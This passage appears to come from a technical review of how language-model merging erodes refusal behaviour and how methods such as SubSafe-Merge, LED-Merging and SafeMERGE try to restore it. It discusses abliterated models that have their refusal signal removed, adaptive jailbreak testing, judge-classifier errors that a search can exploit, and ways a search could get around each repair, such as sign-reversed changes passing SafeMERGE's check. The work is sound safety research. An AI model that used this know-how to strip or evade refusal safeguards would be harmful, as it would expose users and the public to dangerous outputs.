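The Qwen and Llama merges looked about equally safe on fixed prompts. Under the adaptive test, the Qwen merge gave harmful answers more than twice as often, and with five times the computing budget the rates were 40% for Qwen and 12% for Llama. These figures are imprecise because the test used only 50 requests, but a second test, which tried several fixed versions of each request, also found about a threefold difference. The Qwen mathematics merges gave harmful answers to 66–76% of the requests, and the Llama mathematics merges to 22–24%.

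Much of this weakness was already in the original chat models. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 76% of the requests in the second test, so adding mathematics did not make it worse. Gemma-2-9B was the safest of the six chat models on fixed prompts, at 2%, but its rate in the second test was 64% before merging and 60% after. Qwen2.5-14B is a possible exception, because its rate rose from 54% to 70%. A developer can find an inherited weakness before the search by running an adaptive test on the chat model that will serve as the base.

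Fixed prompts may be good enough to steer some searches, even though they can't show whether the winner is safe to release. Most searches use one base model, so they never have to choose between a Qwen merge and a Llama merge. The adaptive test covered six merges based on Qwen2.5-7B, three with mathematics and three with the model trained not to refuse. Fixed prompts ranked these six in the same order as the adaptive test, although they understated the danger of most of them. The two rankings were also similar for Llama, but not for Mistral.

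The main adaptive test took about three hours per model on one processor, while the fixed prompts took minutes. In a search with 1,000 candidates, running the adaptive test on every one would take roughly 3,000 processor-hours. It makes more sense to run adaptive tests on the base model at the start and on a few finalists at the end.

One adaptive test isn't enough either, because a low rate of harmful answers can mean that the model resists attacks or that the test was a poor match for it. The main test found harmful answers from Gemma-2-9B on none of the 50 requests, while the second test found them on 64%. For Phi-4-mini, the main test found them on 28% and the second on 16%.

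### Mistakes by the judge

The classifiers that label the answers also make mistakes, and a search will favour merges that benefit from those mistakes. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, for example, adding mathematics appeared to improve safety, but the gain came largely from requests for copyrighted text. HarmBench's own check for these requests, which looks for near-verbatim copying, flagged none of the answers that the researchers rechecked, although the two classifiers had marked 21% of them as harmful.

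A safety-aware search using these classifiers could have increased the mathematics parent's share because that parent appeared to improve safety. Breaking the score down by type of request would have revealed the problem, since a real improvement in refusal should also show up on requests about weapons or cybercrime.

Adding a second judge did not solve the problem. The researchers labeled 100 answers themselves and compared their labels with the classifiers' using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two-judge rule scored 0.66, while the HarmBench classifier alone scored 0.78. Llama Guard 3, the other judge, scored 0.42 and marked far more answers as unsafe. Hammoud and colleagues used its predecessor, Llama Guard 2, both to select the refusals that guided their search and to score the final merges. If that classifier made systematic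 mistakes, the search may have selected merges that benefited from those mistakes, and the final scores would not have shown the problem. A better test would score the winning merge with a classifier that the search did not use and have people read a sample of the answers on which the two classifiers disagree.

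## Limits on the search and repair after it

A developer can also protect safety without scoring it for every candidate, by restricting which merges the search may build or by repairing the selected merge afterwards. The simplest restriction is a minimum share for the chat model, but this is unreliable, because the Gemma merge with only a 10% share of the base model lost much of the chat model's safety. More precise methods act on particular directions, weights or layers. No published test appears to combine any of them with an evolutionary search.

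### Removing the part of a task vector that affects refusal

*When Skills Meet Safety* proposes SubSafe-Merge, which stops a parent from moving the merge along directions linked to refusal. To find these directions, the method compares the chat model with an "abliterated" version, whose weights someone has edited to remove the internal signal for refusing:

safety vector = chat model's weights − abliterated model's weights

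In each layer, a few directions account for most of this difference, and together they form the safety subspace. The method removes the part of every task vector that lies in it:

merged weights = chat model's weights + Σ λᵢ × (τᵢ − U Uᵀ τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is a task vector after any processing by a method such as TIES, λᵢ is its merge coefficient, and the columns of U are the safety directions, each with length 1.

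In the two-weight example, let parent A, (1.4, 1.9), be the chat model and let the base, (1.0, 2.0), stand in for the abliterated version. The safety vector s is then (0.4, −0.1). Suppose a medical model tuned from A has the task vector m = (−0.2, 0.5). With a single safety direction, the formula becomes

adjusted task vector = m − (s·m ÷ s·s) × s

The product s·m is −0.13 and s·s is 0.17, so the adjusted vector is about (0.11, 0.42). The original vector would have moved the merge partly back towards the unsafe version. The adjusted one is perpendicular to s, so no coefficient can move the merge along s. (The medical study by Zhao and colleagues did the reverse and adjusted the safety vector.)

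As a check, the researchers removed the strongest safety direction from Qwen2.5-7B itself. The attack success rate on fixed prompts rose from 20% to 64%, while accuracy fell by only about one point in both mathematics and general knowledge.

They then merged three chat models with abliterated versions, using a hand-set coefficient of 0.6. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Chat model | Fixed prompts: chat model | Ordinary merge | SubSafe-Merge | Adaptive test: chat model | Ordinary merge | SubSafe-Merge |
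|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 46.0 | 18.2 | 48 | 54 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 30.7 | 18.0 | 22 | 34 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 50 | 68 | 66 |

On fixed prompts, SubSafe-Merge brought all three merges back to about the chat model's level. The adaptive results look even better for Qwen and Llama, but they come from only 50 requests, and Mistral's adaptive rate barely fell. In a second test with jailbreak templates, Qwen and its SubSafe merge both gave harmful answers to 76% of the requests, so the method probably didn't make Qwen harder to attack.

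Math accuracy stayed within two points of the ordinary merge. This is weak evidence that the method preserves skills, because about 99% of the abliterated model's task vector lay in the safety subspace, and removing that part left little more than the original chat model. Only about 0.1% of the task vectors for math and code lay in the subspace, so the method would hardly change them. A harder test would use a parent with both a useful skill and weakened refusal.

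The method is much less effective when a parent lost its tendency to refuse in some other way. The next table shows merges with Qwen2.5-7B, whose own rate is about 20%.

| Other parent | Share of task vector in safety subspace | Attack success rate, ordinary merge | Attack success rate, SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated with the same recipe | 99% | 46% | 18% |
| Abliterated with a different recipe | 32% | 62% | 42% |
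| Fine-tuned on harmless instructions | 3.4% | 28% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned to remove refusals | 0.1% | 47% | 45% |

Harmless fine-tuning is the most relevant case for merge searches, since the models they combine are usually ordinary specialists. SubSafe-Merge might therefore have done little to repair the unsafe merges that Hammoud and colleagues found.

A small overlap with the subspace doesn't show that a parent is safe. The researchers tested six public versions of Qwen2.5-7B that their publishers describe as uncensored or abliterated. Five gave harmful answers to 42–68% of the requests, but only one of these five had a large overlap. The researchers acknowledge that testing a parent directly is more sensitive than measuring its overlap.

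### Giving each weight to one parent

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, try to keep safety and task skills in separate weights. The name stands for "location, election, disjoint", the method's three steps. The first step measures how important each weight is for a skill, using example questions and answers:

importance = average of |weight × gradient of the loss|

For each parent, the method calculates each weight's importance in both the parent and the base model, and elects the weights that rank near the top in both. The disjoint step then drops any weight elected for more than one parent. For example, if weights 1, 2 and 3 are elected for the chat model and weights 3, 4 and 5 for the mathematics model, weight 3 keeps its base value. Weights 1 and 2 take the chat model's changes, and weights 4 and 5 take the mathematics model's, with each change multiplied by that parent's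 merge coefficient.

The table shows results for merges of a Mistral chat model and a mathematics model.

| Model | Attack success rate on HarmBench | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Mathematics model | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| TIES merge | 62.0% | 59.2% |
| LED-Merging without the disjoint step | 63.0% | 72.9% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% |

The disjoint step greatly reduced harmful answers, but it also removed almost all of the gain in mathematics, leaving the merge no better at GSM8K than the chat model alone. The merge's attack success rate was far below that of either parent. Over-refusal could explain part of this difference, but the main results include no test of harmless requests. Ma and colleagues point out that a merge can look safe merely because it has lost the ability to follow instructions.

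The method was more useful for combining a Llama 3 chat model with mathematics and code models. Its merge had an attack success rate of 20.8%, close to the chat model's 21.5%, while a TIES merge reached 41.3%. The method's merge solved 44.6% of the problems on MBPP, a coding test, compared with 1.0% for the chat model and 33.6% for the code model. But its accuracy on GSM8K was 52.4%, compared with about 80% for both the chat and mathematics models.

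### Blending in safe layers

Developers can also repair a model after it is finished. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for chat models that have lost some safety through fine-tuning with adapters on harmless data. Its first step is to train a second adapter on up to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers. This safe adapter can be used for many tasks.

The method then checks the fine-tuned adapter layer by layer. With V for the chat model's weights minus the base model's, and W for the change that fine-tuning made, it calculates

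C = V Vᵀ ÷ ‖V‖

ρ = cosine similarity between W and C W

where ‖V‖ is the size of V. A low ρ means that the change has little in common with the changes that turned the base model into a chat model. If ρ is below a threshold, the method blends in the safe adapter's change, W_safe:

repaired change = α × W + (1 − α) × W_safe

In the two-weight example, with V = (0.4, −0.1) and W = (−0.2, 0.5), ρ is about 0.59. With a threshold of 0.7, the method would repair this layer. If W_safe were (0.3, 0) and α were 0.7, the repaired change would be (−0.05, 0.35).

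The best thresholds were usually between 0.6 and 0.8, and the method repaired 28 to 34 adapter layers per model. Raising the threshold repairs more layers, which makes the model safer but less capable. The table shows results after fine-tuning on GSM8K, with harmful answers given as a percentage of the requests in DirectHarm, a fixed prompt set.

| Model | Harmful answers: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | GSM8K accuracy: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
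|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Three of the four repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the original chat models, and all four kept nearly all of their new skill in mathematics. Choosing layers by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity worked much worse. For Llama-3.1-8B, it left harmful answers at 17.4% and cut accuracy in mathematics to 42.1%. The study used direct requests and no jailbreaks, so the repaired models could still do poorly on adaptive tests.

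The cosine measure also cannot distinguish a change from its opposite, because reversing the sign of every entry in W leaves ρ the same. Djuhera and colleagues write that the measure flags changes perpendicular or opposed to the safety direction, but in the example, the change (−0.4, 0.1) exactly undoes the safety training and still passes the check with a ρ of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning may rarely produce such a change, but a merge search with negative coefficients could.

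*When Skills Meet Safety* compared SubSafe-Merge with a modified version of SafeMERGE on the Qwen merge. Both methods lowered the attack success rate on fixed prompts to about the chat model's level. The comparison does not test SafeMERGE as published, because the modified version cancels changes that overlap too much with the safety subspace, whereas the original repairs changes that overlap too little.

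### Is repairing a few layers enough?

*Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a test suggesting that safety can depend on many layers. Their merge method copies a small share of one parent's weights into the other, choosing weights that differ a lot between the parents and that it estimates to carry important information. They used it with default settings to merge a reasoning model and a safety-trained model, and the result outscored both parents on seven safety benchmarks.

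To find out which layers a merge's safety came from, Lin and colleagues replaced selected layers with the originals from the parent that had received the copied weights. Scores on three safety benchmarks fell for most of the replaced layers. Some layers mattered much more than others, and replacing a few layers slightly improved safety.

If other merges are similar, repairing just the two or three most important layers would recover only part of the lost safety. But the test doesn't show how many layers a repair needs, because it removed safety from a merge that had gained it. Restoring layers one at a time can also miss layers that work only in combination, like those in the hybrids Zong and colleagues built.

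The result is compatible with SubSafe-Merge, which found that removing a single direction per layer had a large effect. The changes that matter may be narrow within each layer but spread over much of the network. In that case, making small corrections to many layers would work better than replacing a few completely.

### Training the merged model

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a repair that takes much more compute. After merging its specialist models, the company trained the merged model further, in what it calls a polishing phase, to fix artefacts of merging and align the model with human preferences.

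Polishing began with supervised fine-tuning. Cohere generated four answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on human preferences, and trained its model on the best one. It then alternated between two kinds of preference training, one using stored pairs of better and worse answers and the other using fresh answers that the reward model scored during training. Cohere found that alternating helped correct losses from earlier rounds.

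The company calls merging "a coarse operation" with no guarantee of reaching a local optimum. Merging lowered the specialists' scores by only 1.8% on average, and a few steps of fine-tuning at a low learning rate brought many scores back to the specialists' level or higher. Polishing also made human raters prefer the model to GPT-4o more often, raising its win rate from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code.

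Cohere writes that polishing had the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond "safely and helpfully". The win rates measure preference, not safety, so they don't show how large that effect was. The finished model gave safe answers to 70.4% of prompts in Cohere's safety test and refused 1.1% of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark.

Cohere also took precautions before merging. It trained all the specialists from the same instruction-following model and gave each one a little data from the other fields. It also built merges that left out one specialist at a time, to find any specialist that damaged the others' skills. A smaller developer could copy this last check without training any more models.

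### Could a search undo the protection?

The methods differ in what they require and in how closely their tests resemble a merge search.

| Method | Requirements | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| SubSafe-Merge | An abliterated version of the chat model | Merges with hand-set coefficients |
| LED-Merging | The base model, examples for every skill including safety, and gradient calculations | Merges with some settings chosen by grid search |
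| SafeMERGE | Base and chat models, plus safety examples and computing power to train an adapter | Fine-tuned models |
| Cohere's polishing | A reward model, preference data and large-scale training | One large merge with weights found mainly by manual search |

A search can't undo SubSafe-Merge's adjustment by changing the coefficients, because every adjusted task vector is perpendicular to the safety subspace. But it can still weaken refusal through other directions, as the parent fine-tuned to remove refusals did despite having almost no overlap with that subspace. Applying TIES after the adjustment could also undo part of it. If TIES discarded the smaller entry of (0.11, 0.42), the remaining vector, (0, 0.42), would again point slightly against the safety vector.

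LED-Merging has more settings that a search could change in ways that undo its protection. On Mistral, the share of weights that each parent could elect had a large effect on both safety and accuracy. The safest setting had an attack success rate of 7.75% and a GSM8K accuracy of 42.4%, while the most accurate reached 53.7% with an attack success rate above 25%. Ma and colleagues also found that giving the mathematics model a larger coefficient brought safety risks back. A search that could adjust these settings and scored merges only on capability would tend to choose the less safe ones.

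SafeMERGE could create a similar problem if the search repaired every candidate before scoring it. With a threshold of 0.7, it would repair a layer with a ρ of 0.69 but not one with 0.71. If repairs reduce capability, the search will favour recipes whose layers just pass. Running the repair once, after the search, avoids this. The developer then has to measure capability again, since the repaired winner may no longer be better than the runners-up.

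The search also cannot exploit training done after the merge, but the training data must include refusals. Guo and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning alone can destroy refusal. If someone later uses the repaired model as a parent in another search, that search can dilute the new safety training like any other weight changes.
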